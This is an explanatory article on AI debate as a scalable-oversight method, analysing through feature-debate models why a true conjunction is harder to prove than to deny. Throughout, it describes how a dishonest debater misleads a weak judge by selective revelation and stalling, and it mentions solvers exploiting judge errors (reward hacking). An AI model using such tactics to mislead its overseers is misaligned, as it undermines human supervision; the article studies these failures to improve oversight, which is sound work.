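# Asymmetric burden of proof in AI debate: why a true conjunction is harder to prove than to deny

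## What is AI debate, and what can the debaters show the judge?

AI debate is a method for supervising AI systems whose answers people cannot check on their own. Two AI systems argue for different answers to the same question, and a judge weaker than either of them picks the winner. The winner's gain equals the loser's loss. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate as a training method in *AI safety via debate* (2018), because a system that loses whenever it defends a false answer should learn to give true ones.

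Debate works only if the true side can make its case within the debate's limits, and on some questions the true side must show far more than the false side. Burden of proof here means how much a side must show the judge to win.

### Why supervision needs an opponent

Many methods of training AI systems depend at some point on human approval, which becomes less reliable as tasks get harder. People can demonstrate some tasks for the system to imitate, such as picking up a block with a robotic gripper. They can't demonstrate others, such as a backflip by a simulated robot, but can still judge the result. On harder tasks, an answer's flaws may be too subtle for the judge to notice. A second AI system could point out a flaw, but its criticism may itself be wrong, so somebody has to point that out too, and so on. Irving and colleagues followed this regress to arrive at debate, in which two AI systems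 attack each other's statements until the remaining dispute is simple enough for the judge to settle.

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives a more current example: an AI agent carrying out a research project in quantitative social science. Such a project involves many decisions with several defensible options, and some requirements that nobody thought to write down. The agent might compute hundreds of statistics for different subgroups and then build its paper around the most surprising one. Even an expert would struggle to judge the finished product directly. An opponent rewarded for exposing errors has a reason to look for this kind of cherry-picking.

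The general problem is called scalable oversight. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) describes it as the problem of giving AI systems accurate feedback during training when human judges have limited skill and time. OpenAI's *AI safety via debate* (2018), which announced the original paper, compares the judge to a jury listening to expert witnesses. The jurors know less than the witnesses but may still be able to tell which witness has the better argument.

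Irving and colleagues also offered a reason for optimism from complexity theory, which classifies problems by the resources needed to solve them. They model the judge as an efficient algorithm H, whose running time grows only polynomially with the length of the question q. Working alone, H can solve the problems in the class P. If one system may give H a supporting statement x to check, H can also settle problems in NP, whose solutions are easy to verify. If an opponent may then reply with y, the first system wins if there is some x such that H accepts (q, x, y) for every possible y. Each further exchange adds another "there is" or "for every". If the number of exchanges can also grow polynomially, debate can settle every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.

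The result assumes perfect play by debaters with unlimited computing power, and Irving and colleagues present it only as an analogy. In practice, they need the more modest claim that lying in a debate is harder than refuting a lie. They say it is an empirical question whether this holds in a given setting.

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind used debate to train a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on mathematics problems. The same model played both a solver and a critic that attacked the solution, and a weaker model judged. The solver learned to exploit the judge's mistakes much less with the critic than without it. This benefit depended on a word limit. In early runs without the limit, the critic wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every debate.

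### One debate from question to verdict

Suppose two debaters, usually called Alice and Bob in papers on debate, are asked where someone should go on holiday. Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali. They then take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit. Bob starts ahead because Bali is warmer. Alice objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The debate ends when they reach the limit, or when one debater has nothing left to say that could change the judge's mind and resigns. The judge then picks the winner, having been told, for example, to prefer whoever said the most useful true thing.

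The debaters leave most of the subject untouched, including Bali's beaches and the Alaskan summer. Irving and colleagues designed debate this way because a full list of considerations would be too long for the judge to read. All the arguments and counterarguments together form a tree, and a debate follows a single path through it. If both debaters choose their moves well, the path is evidence about the tree, much as one game of Go between two professionals lets an amateur guess which is the better player. The rules have to keep the debate short. Alice may not switch from Alaska to Hawaii halfway through, since that concedes that Bali beat her original answer. Debaters also don't have to answer everything the opponent has said, as they would in competitive debating between people. Exposing a flaw in one of the opponent's arguments is enough.

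The reward is zero-sum, so whatever helps one debater hurts the other. Kenton and colleagues, for example, sampled eight verdicts from the judge for each debate. The solver's reward was the fraction r of verdicts in its favor, and the critic's was 1 − r. These rewards add up to one instead of zero, but the incentives are the same. A scheme that rewarded both debaters for seeming honest would encourage them to agree on a consistent pair of lies, because neither would have any reason to expose the other.

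In the original proposal, each debater chooses its own answer, and both may choose the same one. Experimenters often assign one debater the true answer and the other a false one, because if the honest debater beats every liar, honesty is the best strategy for a debater that is free to choose. The judge may be a person or a weaker AI system, and Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested both in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. After training, the developer can skip the debate and take the answer directly.

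### Feature debate

It is hard to work out in advance who should win a debate in natural language, so Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, built a model in which the winner can be calculated. They took the idea from an experiment by Irving and colleagues, in which two debaters saw a handwritten digit and showed the judge a few of its pixels. One debater might reveal the curve at the bottom of a 5 to make it look like a 6, and the other might answer with pixels in the top right corner, where most sixes have none.

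In a feature debate, the world is an infinite list of features w₁, w₂, w₃, …, each a number between 0 and 1. A feature that can only be present or absent is 1 if present and 0 if absent. The question is a function f of these features, and f(w), also between 0 and 1, is the true answer in world w. This covers yes-or-no questions as well as questions of degree or probability. The judge knows how probable each world is but not which one is actual.

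Both debaters see the entire world. They give their answers, a₁ and a₂, at the same time, and a coin toss decides who argues first. A debater can argue only by naming a feature that nobody has revealed yet and stating its value. Each debater does this N times, so the judge sees 2N features.

Kovařík and Carey leave lies about features out of their analysis because lying would not benefit a debater. The judge can check any one feature per debate, so if a debater misstated a value, the opponent would point to it, and the judge would check it and penalize the debater who lied. A dishonest debater can still defend a false answer, but only by choosing which features to reveal.

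After the last revelation the judge forms a final belief b, the average value of f over all worlds that fit the revealed features, with each world weighted by its probability. The first debater's payoff is

u₁ = |b − a₂| − |b − a₁|

and the second debater receives −u₁. A debater thus gains from being close to the judge's final belief and from the opponent being far from it. The true answer appears nowhere in the formula. It can influence the payoff only through the features that the judge gets to see.

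Suppose a picture has nine pixels, each independently dark or light with equal probability, and the question is what share of them is dark. Six are dark, so the true answer is 2/3. The judge starts with a belief of 1/2, which rises by 1/18 for each dark pixel revealed and falls by 1/18 for each light one. The honest debater answers 2/3, the dishonest debater answers 1/2, and each may reveal two pixels. The honest debater reveals two dark pixels and the dishonest debater reveals two light ones, which returns the judge's belief to 1/2. The honest debater's payoff is 0 − 1/6, a loss, even though both debaters showed the judge only true pixels.

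Part of the fault lies with the naive judge, who updates correctly on what each pixel looks like but ignores the fact that a debater with an interest in the outcome picked it. Kovařík and Carey compare this assumption to "naive Bayes", a statistical shortcut that treats pieces of evidence as independent. The assumption makes the judge less accurate if each debater has four revelations instead of two. The dishonest debater runs out of light pixels after three turns and uses the fourth to reveal a feature that has nothing to do with the picture, which is always possible because the list of features is infinite. The naive judge gives each of the two pixels still hidden an even chance of being dark and ends at 5/9. A judge who wondered why the dishonest debater had changed the subject would suspect that no light pixels were left and would arrive at 2/3.

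The debaters also cannot make a general claim, such as that most of the picture is dark, or challenge each other to defend one. Kovařík and Carey's model therefore isolates one part of the problem, the case in which a debater can win only by showing the judge evidence. It should not be read as a forecast of how debates in natural language will go, because Kovařík and Carey think that high-level claims of this kind are probably critical to the success of debate.

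### Debate error and truth promotion

Debate error is the distance |a − f(w)| between the answer that wins the debate, a, and the true answer, f(w). In the nine-pixel debate where each debater makes two revelations, the winning answer is 1/2 and the error is 1/6.

Both debaters see the world and know how the judge reasons, so before answering they can work out where the judge's belief will end up if both argue as well as possible. Each debater's reward falls as its answer moves away from that belief, so the best answer is the belief itself. In the nine-pixel debate, the best answer for both debaters is 1/2, even though they can see that the truth is 2/3. The honest debater was therefore not just unlucky in its opponent.

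In other feature debates, speaking order matters because the last debater can choose a revelation that nobody can answer. Under best play, the judge therefore has two possible final beliefs, one for each order. Kovařík and Carey prove that when a coin toss decides the order, the optimal answers are exactly those between these two beliefs, inclusive. The largest possible error under best play is the distance from the truth to the farther of the two beliefs.

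A debate is truth-promoting if best play by both debaters leads to zero error in every possible world. If the error can be positive but never exceeds some number ε, the debate is ε-truth-promoting. A weaker version requires only that the average error over all worlds stay below ε. The worst-case and average errors can differ a good deal. When each debater makes two revelations about a nine-pixel picture, the error is highest for entirely dark or entirely light pictures, at 7/18, or about 0.39. The average over all 512 possible pictures is about 0.13.

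Buhl and colleagues ask for much the same property in any debate they would use for training. When both sides play their best, no dishonest answer should score higher than an honest one. They also require that debaters with realistic computing power be able to find this best play. In feature debate, this second condition is assumed to hold, so any failure in it occurs even with perfect debaters.

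More revelations bring the error down. For the picture with six dark pixels and three light ones, best play gives these results:

| Revelations per debater (N) | Judge's final belief | Debate error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 to 3 | 1/2 | 1/6 |
| 4 | 5/9 | 1/9 |
| 5 | 11/18 | 1/18 |
| 6 | 2/3 | 0 |

Up to the third revelation, the two debaters cancel each other out. From the fourth on, only the honest debater has anything relevant left to reveal, and the judge's belief begins to move towards the truth. An entirely dark picture takes nine revelations, because the honest debater has to reveal every pixel. The opponent has no light pixel to point to and can spend all nine turns on features that have no bearing on the picture.

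## Why does proving a conjunction take more evidence than denying it?

Suppose a picture has nine pixels, all dark. If the question is what share of the picture is dark, each pixel the honest debater shows raises the judge's estimate by the same amount. But if the question is whether all nine pixels are dark, the judge starts at a probability of 1/512 and reaches only 1/32 after seeing four dark ones, so showing part of the picture gains the honest debater almost nothing.

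"All nine pixels are dark" is a conjunction, a claim that is true only if all its parts, called conjuncts, are true. Kovařík and Carey use conjunctions as their example of unfair questions, on which one side needs a more complex argument than the other. Conjunctions are common in debate. According to Li and colleagues, a classic strategy is to support a claim with several smaller claims and argue that if all of these are correct, so is the original.

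### Ten doors and three turns

Suppose the question is whether all ten fire doors in a building are unlocked, and in fact they are. In a feature debate, each door is a feature that equals 1 if the door is unlocked and 0 if it is locked, so the question becomes whether features 1 to K all equal 1, with K = 10. The judge thinks each door is equally likely to be locked or unlocked, regardless of the others. Each debater may reveal N = 3 features.

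Before the debate, the judge gives the conjunction a probability of 2⁻¹⁰, or about 0.1%. The honest debater reveals that doors 1, 2 and 3 are unlocked, and each reveal doubles that probability. The opponent is defending the answer "no" but has no locked door to show, and showing an unlocked one would only help the honest debater. So the opponent reveals three irrelevant facts, such as that the lobby has a carpet, which don't change the probability. The judge ends at 2⁻⁷, or about 0.8%.

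If the honest debater answers 1 and the opponent answers 0, the honest debater's payoff is 1/128 − 127/128, or about −0.98, where the worst possible payoff is −1. Under best play, both debaters answer 1/128, and the debate error is 127/128, or about 0.99.

Now suppose door 7 is locked. The debater who answers "no" is the honest one and needs only one turn to show the judge door 7. The judge's belief falls to zero, and nothing the other debater reveals can raise it again. One revelation would be enough even if the building had a thousand doors.

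The imbalance comes from the way a judge should update on a conjunction. If each conjunct is true with probability q, independently of the rest, then seeing a true one divides the judge's belief in the conjunction by q, and seeing a false one reduces it to zero. If the judge looks at a random conjunct, a belief of b becomes b/q with probability q and 0 with probability 1 − q, which averages to b. The naive judge's arithmetic is therefore right for conjuncts picked at random, but an opponent doesn't pick at random and would have shown a false conjunct if they had one.

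Each unlocked door doubles the judge's belief, but the belief starts so low that it is only 12.5% after seven doors and 50% after nine. The tenth door raises it about as much as the first nine together. An honest debater who can show that most of a long conjunction is true is therefore in nearly the same position as one who can show very little of it.

The order of the speakers makes no difference in this debate, because neither debater can undo what the other has revealed. Kovařík and Carey suggest reversing the order to spot debates that have gone wrong. If the payoffs change a lot, the debate is probably far from truth-promoting. This test detects debates in which the last speaker has a large advantage, but the debate about the ten doors would pass it, even though the judge ends up almost as wrong as possible.

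### Enough revelations, and one too few

With ten turns, the honest debater could have shown the judge every door. Kovařík and Carey's Proposition 9 generalizes this. It shows that a feature debate in which each debater has N turns is truth-promoting if the answer depends on at most N features. Either debater can reveal all the relevant features without the opponent's help, after which the judge's belief equals the true answer. The debater who wants a high belief can therefore stop it from ending below the true answer, and the one who wants a low belief can stop it from ending above, so under best play it ends at the true answer.

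The proposition holds for every question that depends on so few features, not only for conjunctions. But the relevant number is N, the number of turns each debater gets, not the 2N features the judge sees. With nine turns each, the judge would see 18 features, nearly twice as many as there are doors. The judge would still end at 50%, because half of those features would be irrelevant ones about carpets and the weather.

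In Proposition 10, Kovařík and Carey show that the guarantee fails with one extra feature. If the answer depends on N + 1 features, the debate error can be 1, the largest possible. Their proof uses a conjunction of N + 1 features in a world where all of them hold. The dishonest debater reveals only irrelevant features, and the honest debater runs out of turns after revealing N conjuncts, with one still hidden.

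Ten doors and nine turns fit this description, but the error is only 1/2. When each feature is equally likely to be 0 or 1, the error in the world where the conjunction holds is 1 − (1/2)ᴷ⁻ᴺ. This equals 1/2 when K = N + 1 and approaches 1 only as the number of hidden conjuncts grows.

Kovařík and Carey get an error of exactly 1 in their appendix by using a different prior. They replace the doors with dials that can point to any number between 0 and 1, all equally likely, and the question is whether every dial points to exactly 1. The probability that a hidden dial does so is zero. A judge who has seen all the dials but one, each pointing to 1, therefore still gives the conjunction a probability of zero. Seeing the last dial point to 1 would raise that probability to 1, but the honest debater has no turn left to show it.

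Kovařík and Carey's claim that multiplying features that are 0 or 1 with equal probability would give the same result isn't quite right. The product is just the conjunction again, and with one feature hidden the error is 1/2. Another of their suggestions comes closer, which is to keep the dials, raise each reading to a high power m, and multiply the results. A hidden dial then contributes a factor of 1/(m + 1) on average. If m is 99 and the other dials all point to 1, the judge's final estimate is 0.01 and the error is 0.99.

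The same error can occur with doors if unlocked ones are rare. If only one door in a hundred is unlocked, a single hidden door leaves the judge with a 1% probability that every door is unlocked, even when that is true. The size of the judge's error on a true conjunction therefore depends on how many conjuncts stay hidden and how unlikely the judge thinks it is that those are all true.

### How often does the worst case come up?

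An error of 0.99 may not matter much if it almost never occurs. In the building where each door is equally likely to be locked or unlocked, all ten are unlocked in one world out of 1,024. In each of the other 1,023, a debater can show the judge a locked door, so the error is zero. The average error is therefore 1/1,024 × 127/128, or about 0.001. For the dials, the average error is zero because the chance that they all point to exactly 1 is zero. Kovařík and Carey's worst-case measure still includes the world where they all do, because it covers any world that has a positive chance of the actual world falling within any given distance of it, however small.

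The judge is also hard to fault for doubting a claim that was true but unlikely. Somebody who expects ten coin tosses to come out at random, and has seen three of them land heads, should still doubt that all ten did. The debate moved this judge toward the truth, raising the belief in a true claim from 0.1% to 0.8%, but 0.8% is still too low to be useful.

Other models of debate use average error from the start. Heckett and Conitzer (2025), in *Designing Rules for Choosing a Winner in a Debate*, imagine a politician who hears two economists argue over the minimum wage. Each economist may present four historical examples, which the politician can check. The politician believes that one side has 32 supporting examples to choose from and the other only 8, but doesn't know which side is which. Heckett and Conitzer define the error of a rule for picking the winner as the probability that the wrong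 economist wins, averaged over all possible arrangements of the examples. A rule could fail completely in some rare arrangement and still have a low average error.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) likewise counts a debate protocol as successful if best play leads the AI system to answer almost all questions drawn from some fixed distribution correctly. Li and colleagues explain that if developers train debaters to win as often as possible on average, an average guarantee is enough to make them honest on all but a small fraction of questions. A worst-case guarantee makes honesty the best policy on every question.

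A low average error can be misleading for conjunctions because it can be very easy to achieve. A judge who skipped the debate about the ten doors and always answered "no" would have an average error of 0.00098, compared with 0.00097 with the debate. The remaining errors are concentrated in the cases where the answer is "yes", and they affect every one of those cases. A system trained on such debates would learn to answer "almost certainly not" every time, even when it could see that all the doors were unlocked.

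The average also depends heavily on how likely the conjuncts are. Suppose the building has 20 doors, each debater has five turns, and each door is unlocked with probability 0.95. All 20 are now unlocked in 0.95²⁰ of worlds, or 36%. In those worlds, the honest debater shows five unlocked doors, 15 stay hidden, and the judge ends at 0.95¹⁵, or 46%. The error is 0.54 there and zero everywhere else, which gives an average of about 0.19. In general, the average error is qᴷ × (1 − qᴷ⁻ᴺ). For 20 doors and five turns, it changes with q as follows:

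| Chance that each door is unlocked (q) | Worlds in which all 20 are unlocked | Judge's final belief in those worlds | Debate error in those worlds | Average error over all worlds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 0.0001% | 0.003% | 1.00 | 0.000001 |
| 0.8 | 1.2% | 3.5% | 0.96 | 0.01 |
| 0.9 | 12% | 21% | 0.79 | 0.10 |
| 0.95 | 36% | 46% | 0.54 | 0.19 |
| 0.99 | 82% | 86% | 0.14 | 0.11 |

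As unlocked doors become more common, the conjunction is true more often, but the judge also becomes more willing to believe it. The average error is therefore small at both ends of the table and largest in between. For independent conjuncts and a judge with an accurate prior, it can never exceed 1/4. If p is the probability that the conjunction holds and b is the judge's final belief when it does, the average error is p(1 − b). Seeing true conjuncts can only raise the judge's belief, so p is at most b. The average error is then at most b(1 − b), which is never more than 1/4.

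The questions people would want to settle by debate are probably closer to the middle of the table than to the top row. Nobody would ask for a debate about whether 20 coin tosses all came up heads. But a good AI agent gets most of its steps right, so "every step in this analysis is sound" could easily be true a third of the time.

Without a debate, the judge would answer 0.36 in every world, for an average error of 0.46. Even at q = 0.95, the debate reduces that error to 0.19. Nearly all of the improvement comes from worlds with a locked door, because this form of debate is very good at exposing false conjunctions but does little for true ones. The locked-door worlds' contribution to the average error falls from 0.23 to zero, while the contribution from worlds in which every door is unlocked falls only from 0.23 to 0.19.

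The outcome also depends on which answers the debaters may give. So far they could give any probability, but Kovařík and Carey note that a designer may allow only "yes" and "no". At 46%, the judge is closer to "no", so "no" wins in every world where all the doors are unlocked, and the average error rises from 0.19 to 0.36. With seven turns each instead of five, the judge would end at 51% and "yes" would win. The debaters would then give the right answer in every world, with 13 of the 20 doors still hidden. A yes-or-no debate needs only enough evidence to move the judge past 50%, but an honest debater who falls just short gets no credit for coming close.

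### A judge with the wrong prior

The worst case becomes common when the conjunction is often true but the judge still doubts the hidden conjuncts. A judge with an accurate prior can't make this mistake very often, because when independent conjuncts are usually all true, the judge expects them to be. This keeps the average error in the table below 1/4. The limit doesn't apply to a judge with an inaccurate prior.

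Kovařík and Carey acknowledge this in a footnote, saying that the failures they illustrate in worst-case worlds might become the norm with a biased judge. They suggest modelling such a judge as one who updates correctly but starts from a prior that differs from the true distribution of worlds. In the example of the 20 doors, each unlocked with probability 0.95, a judge who thinks each door is equally likely to be locked or unlocked gives the conjunction a probability of 0.003% after seeing five unlocked doors. The judge's error is close to 1 in the 36% of worlds where the conjunction holds, so the average error is 0.36. If each door were unlocked with probability 0.999, the conjunction would hold in 98% of worlds, and the same judge would be wrong in nearly all of them.

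Any method of supervision will fail if the judge's beliefs are wrong enough, but with conjunctions a small mistake is enough, because the judge repeats it for every hidden conjunct. Suppose the judge thinks each door is unlocked with probability 0.9 when the true figure is 0.95. Over 15 hidden doors, this reduces the judge's final belief that all the doors are unlocked from 46% to 21% and raises the average error from 0.19 to 0.28. Overestimating the probability does no harm in the model, because the opponent can still point to any door that is locked. A judge who puts it at 0.99 ends at 86% when all the doors are unlocked, and the average error falls to 0.05.

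A judge can be right about each door's probability of being unlocked and still have the wrong prior for the conjunction. In the example with ten doors and three turns, suppose that a caretaker unlocks every door on half of all mornings. On the other mornings, each door is locked or unlocked with equal probability. Any given door is then unlocked 75% of the time, and all ten are unlocked about half the time. A judge who knows about the caretaker and sees three unlocked doors will conclude that the caretaker probably unlocked them all, and will give the conjunction a probability of 89%. A judge who knows only the 75% figure and treats the doors as independent arrives at 0.75⁷, or 13%. The average error is 0.06 for the judge who knows about the caretaker and 0.43 for the one who doesn't.

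The steps of an AI agent's work may be related in a similar way, since an agent competent enough to get three difficult steps right is more likely to have got the others right. A judge who weighs each step separately would then reject much sound work, even after an honest debater has used every turn to defend it.

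## Which other questions have the same imbalance, and which do not?

To prove that all ten fire doors are unlocked, a debater has to show the judge all ten, while an opponent can refute the claim by showing one locked door. For any yes-or-no question, we can likewise count how many features a debater must reveal before the hidden ones can no longer change the answer. Computer scientists call a set of features that settles the answer in this way a certificate. More exactly, if f is the answer to the question in each world, a set of features is a certificate in world w if f has the same value in every world that agrees with w on that set.

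Buhrman and de Wolf (2002), in *Complexity Measures and Decision Tree Complexity*, take the size of the smallest certificate in each world and measure a question by the largest of these sizes. This measure does not show the imbalance, because it is ten for both "all ten doors are unlocked" and "at least one of the ten doors is unlocked", although the hard side is "yes" in the first case and "no" in the second. Buhrman and de Wolf therefore also use separate measures for worlds where the answer is "yes" and worlds where it is "no". Dahiya and Mahajan (2022), in *On (Simple) Decision Tree Rank*, use the same two measures.

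### How many features prove a claim, and how many refute it

*Lower bounds on quantum query complexity for symmetric functions* (Nair, Patro and Mittal, 2021) gives a rule for claims that depend only on how many of *K* features hold. The rule uses the longest unbroken range of counts, from *a* to *b*, that includes the actual count and gives the same answer throughout. The honest debater has to show *a* features that hold, to rule out smaller counts, and *K* − *b* features that don't, to rule out larger ones. If six of nine pixels are dark and the claim is that more than half are, the range runs from 5 to 9, so showing five dark pixels is enough.

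| Claim about K features | Features that prove it | Features that refute it | With nine features |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All of them hold | K | 1 | 9 against 1 |
| At least one holds | 1 | K | 1 against 9 |
| At least t hold | t | K − t + 1 | 3 against 7 (for t = 3) |
| More than half hold (K odd) | (K + 1)/2 | (K + 1)/2 | 5 against 5 |
| Exactly t hold (t between 1 and K − 1) | K | t + 1 if too many hold, K − t + 1 if too few | 9 against 4 or 7 (for t = 3) |
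| An odd number hold | K | K | 9 against 9 |

For the first four claims, the two numbers add up to K + 1, so whatever makes the claim easier to prove makes it harder to refute by the same amount. For example, changing the claim from "all nine doors are unlocked" to "at least eight of the nine doors are unlocked" lowers the number of doors needed to prove it from 9 to 8 and raises the number needed to refute it from 1 to 2.

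The table also shows which questions can require one side to show many doors. Zhang and Li (2026), in *Certificate Complexity of Elementary Symmetric Boolean Functions of Arbitrary Degree*, use Dahiya and Mahajan's result that the larger of the two numbers equals K − ℓ + 1, where ℓ is the length of the shortest range that gives the same answer throughout. For "all nine", ℓ is 1 because only nine makes it true. For "an odd number", ℓ is also 1 because the answer changes at every step, so both questions can require showing every door. Zhang and Li apply the formula to questions related to the odd-number one, such as whether the unlocked doors can form an odd number of different pairs. In the worst case, a debater has to show all the doors, or all but one.

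A debater with a certificate that fits into N turns can settle the question whatever the opponent reveals, so a yes-or-no feature debate is truth-promoting if each side's certificates fit into N turns. This condition is weaker than the one in Kovařík and Carey's Proposition 9, which requires all the relevant features to fit. For example, five turns each are enough to settle whether most of nine pixels are dark, even though all nine are relevant.

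With fewer turns, a debate about a majority can still go fairly well. Suppose all nine pixels are dark, each pixel was equally likely to be dark or light, and each debater has three turns. After seeing three dark pixels, the judge gives "more than half are dark" a probability of 57/64, or 89%, but "all nine are dark" only 1/64. Close cases remain hard. If five pixels are dark and four are light, the judge is still at 50% after each debater has taken four turns.

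Claims that combine "every" and "some" can take little evidence to prove or to refute. Suppose a building has ten floors with ten doors each, and the claim is that every floor has at least one unlocked door. A debater can prove it by showing one unlocked door on each floor, or refute it by showing that all ten doors on one floor are locked. Either way, ten of the hundred doors are enough. Buhrman and de Wolf use a question of this form as an example in which the certificate size, the number of features needed to prove the answer, is only the square root of the total number of features.

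The imbalance can also be large for claims that don't depend on a simple count. In *Decision Trees* (2006), Arora and Barak consider whether a network connects n points, such as towns linked by roads. Each feature is whether a direct road joins two particular towns. A debater needs to show n − 1 roads to prove that the network connects all the towns, but to prove that it doesn't, a debater has to split the towns into two groups and show that no road runs between them, which can take n²/4 features. With 20 towns, the first proof takes 19 features and the second can take 100.

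### Claims that something is absent

Arora and Barak compare questions with short certificates for "yes" to the class NP, in which every "yes" has a short proof that is easy to check. They compare questions with short certificates for "no" to coNP, in which every "no" has such a proof. For example, if a van can visit 50 addresses in under 200 kilometers, a route that does so proves it. If it can't, there may be no short proof, and computer scientists don't know of a general way to write one.

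The comparison with ordinary computation fails for questions where both "yes" and "no" are easy to prove. Every certificate for "yes" must share a feature with every certificate for "no", since otherwise both could hold at once. Arora and Barak use this to show that if no certificate needs more than C features, somebody working alone can find the answer by looking up at most C² features. No such result is known for ordinary computation, where some problems in both NP and coNP have no known fast algorithm.

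Many claims people would want an AI system to establish are conjunctions, even when they contain no "and". "This code has no bug" means the code behaves correctly on every input, so one failing input refutes it. "This document never mentions the merger" is a claim about every sentence, so one quotation refutes it. "Every step of this proof is valid" requires checking each step, but one invalid step makes it false. In all three cases, the debater who says that something is absent has to make the longer argument.

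Rewording the question doesn't remove the imbalance. If the judge asks whether the code has a bug, one failing input now proves "yes", and proving "no" requires covering every input. This swaps the table's two columns, but a debater who thinks the code is sound still has to cover as much as before. Rewording also doesn't change the payoffs in feature debate.

The judge needs fewer features if each one can cover more of the document. If the judge accepts the result of a text search as a single feature, that result is enough to conclude that the document never mentions the merger. But the judge then has to trust the search, which may miss a sentence that describes the merger in other words.

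### Parity and stalling

Equal burdens don't guarantee a useful debate. Suppose a hallway lamp is on when an odd number of its ten switches are up. This is a question of parity (whether a number is odd or even). If each switch is equally likely to be up or down, a judge who has seen nine of them still gives the lamp a 50% chance of being on, and becomes certain only after seeing the tenth.

Kovařík and Carey show that 1/2 is the only optimal answer for both debaters in the parity debate, unless a single debater can reveal all ten switches. The debate error is therefore 1/2 in every world, compared with an average of about 0.001 for the ten fire doors. The judge started at 1/2, so the parity debate wastes time but doesn't mislead them.

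If up-switches are rare, the judge's belief swings as they are revealed. Suppose each switch has a 1% chance of being up and the judge starts with a 9% probability that the lamp is on. Learning of one up-switch raises this to 92%, and learning of a second lowers it to 7%. In a world with many up-switches, the last speaker can decide which way the judge leans at the end, but such worlds are rare unless the judge's prior is wrong. Unlike the problem with conjunctions, this one would show up if the speakers spoke in the opposite order.

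Kovařík and Carey also describe stalling, in which the dishonest debater uses up the opponent's turns. Suppose the question is whether a building is safe to open, and it is. The dishonest debater takes one turn to reveal that the fire alarm failed a test. The honest debater can answer in one turn that an engineer has since repaired it. But if the judge won't accept the repair without seeing that the engineer replaced the sensor, fixed the wiring, repeated the test and signed the report, the answer takes four turns. If the honest debater has ten turns, two problems like this would use up eight of them.

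In the model, Kovařík and Carey multiply the original question f by a function S(x, y), where x is a possible problem and y its fix. S is 0 if x = 1 and y ≠ 1, and 1 otherwise. Both features work like the dials that replaced the doors earlier, so the chance that x is exactly 1 is zero and S has no effect on the judge's initial belief. When the dishonest debater reveals that x = 1, the belief drops to zero, because the judge thinks the fix is as unlikely as the problem was. Replacing y with a conjunction of k features forces the honest debater to spend k turns answering that single move. Stalling therefore depends on the same imbalance, but the conjunction matters only after the opponent has raised a problem.

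### Evidence that adds up

Debate works better when no single feature can settle the question and each contributes a limited amount. Kovařík and Carey model this as a debate about a hidden fact X, such as whether a used car is reliable. Every feature is evidence about X, and once X is known, the features are independent of each other. Learning the value of a feature multiplies the odds of X by

P(value | X is true) / P(value | X is false).

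The logarithms of these ratios add up. The debater arguing for X should therefore reveal the N facts that raise the odds most, and the opponent should reveal the N facts that lower them most. The speaking order makes no difference, and both debaters have the same single best answer.

Suppose the judge starts at even odds that the car is reliable. Three facts in its favor multiply the odds by 8, 4 and 2, and two facts against it divide them by 4 and 2. In base-2 logarithms, the favorable facts add 3, 2 and 1, and the unfavorable ones subtract 2 and 1. With two turns each, the debaters leave the judge at +2, which is odds of 4 to 1, or 80%. All five facts together give +3, or 89%. The judge is off by only nine percentage points because the debaters left out just the weakest favorable fact.

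The result is much worse if one side's evidence comes in small pieces. Suppose the judge starts at even odds that the car is reliable, ten facts each double those odds, and two facts each divide them by eight. All the evidence together makes the odds 16 to 1, or a probability of 94%. But if each debater has two turns and presents one fact per turn, the judge ends at 1 to 16, or 6%. As with a conjunction, the honest debater has a good case that takes too long to present.

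A judge can at least notice this danger. If the debaters play their strongest facts first, no remaining fact is stronger than those already played, so the judge can stop once the debater who is behind can no longer catch up in the remaining turns. A judge who also knows how many relevant facts exist can put an upper bound on how far the hidden ones could move the answer. This doesn't work for the fire doors, because Kovařík and Carey assume that each piece of evidence has limited strength, and one locked door lowers the log-odds of the conjunction by an infinite amount.

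Their Proposition 13 covers questions on which later features matter less and less. Estimating the cost of a house extension is roughly like this, since labor and materials matter far more than door handles. Feature i can change the answer by at most L/2ⁱ, so the limit is L/2 for feature 1, L/4 for feature 2, and so on. Each argument reveals one binary digit of a feature. The judge learns which half of the range the value lies in from the first digit, and which quarter from the second.

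An honest debater should number the features from most to least important and reveal their digits in the order 1, then 1, 2, then 1, 2, 3, and so on. After n(n + 1)/2 turns, the remaining error is at most L(n + 2)/2ⁿ⁺¹, even if the opponent reveals nothing useful. With L = 1, this bound is 0.19 after ten turns, 0.06 after 21 and 0.006 after 55. Kovařík and Carey state a simpler bound, L/2^⌊√N⌋. The last step of their proof contains a mistake, so the proof doesn't establish that bound for short debates, but the error shrinks about as fast as they say.

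This guarantee doesn't help with conjunctions. Even the last of the ten doors can change the answer from 1 to 0 on its own, so L would have to be at least 1,024. The limit on the error would then stay above 1 until each debater had 91 turns, although ten turns are enough to show every door.

### Proving every part and still falling short

So far, a debater who revealed a feature left no doubt about it, but in practice a debater may only be able to show that each conjunct is probably true. Suppose the judge can't inspect the doors and has to rely on reports that each leave a 5% doubt. With 20 doors and independent doubts, the judge gives the conjunction a probability of only 0.95²⁰, or about 36%, even after the honest debater has presented a report on every door.

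Extra turns to repeat the reports won't help the honest debater. To raise the probability of the whole conjunction to 95%, the honest debater would need to reduce the doubt about each door from 5% to about 0.26%. An opponent defending "no" can rely on the existing doubts adding up, without casting new doubt on any particular door.

Legal scholars have argued about this since L. Jonathan Cohen, a philosopher, presented it as a paradox in *The Probable and the Provable* (1977). In most civil cases in the United States, a plaintiff has to show that a claim, which is made up of several elements, is more likely true than not. *The Conjunction Problem and the Logic of Jury Findings* (Schwartz and Sober, 2017) uses the example of negligence, where the plaintiff has to show that the defendant breached a duty, that the breach caused harm, and that there were damages. If each element has a probability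 of 60% and the elements are independent, the whole claim has a probability of 0.6³, or 21.6%. The plaintiff therefore wins if the jury applies the standard to each element separately, but loses if it applies the standard to the claim as a whole.

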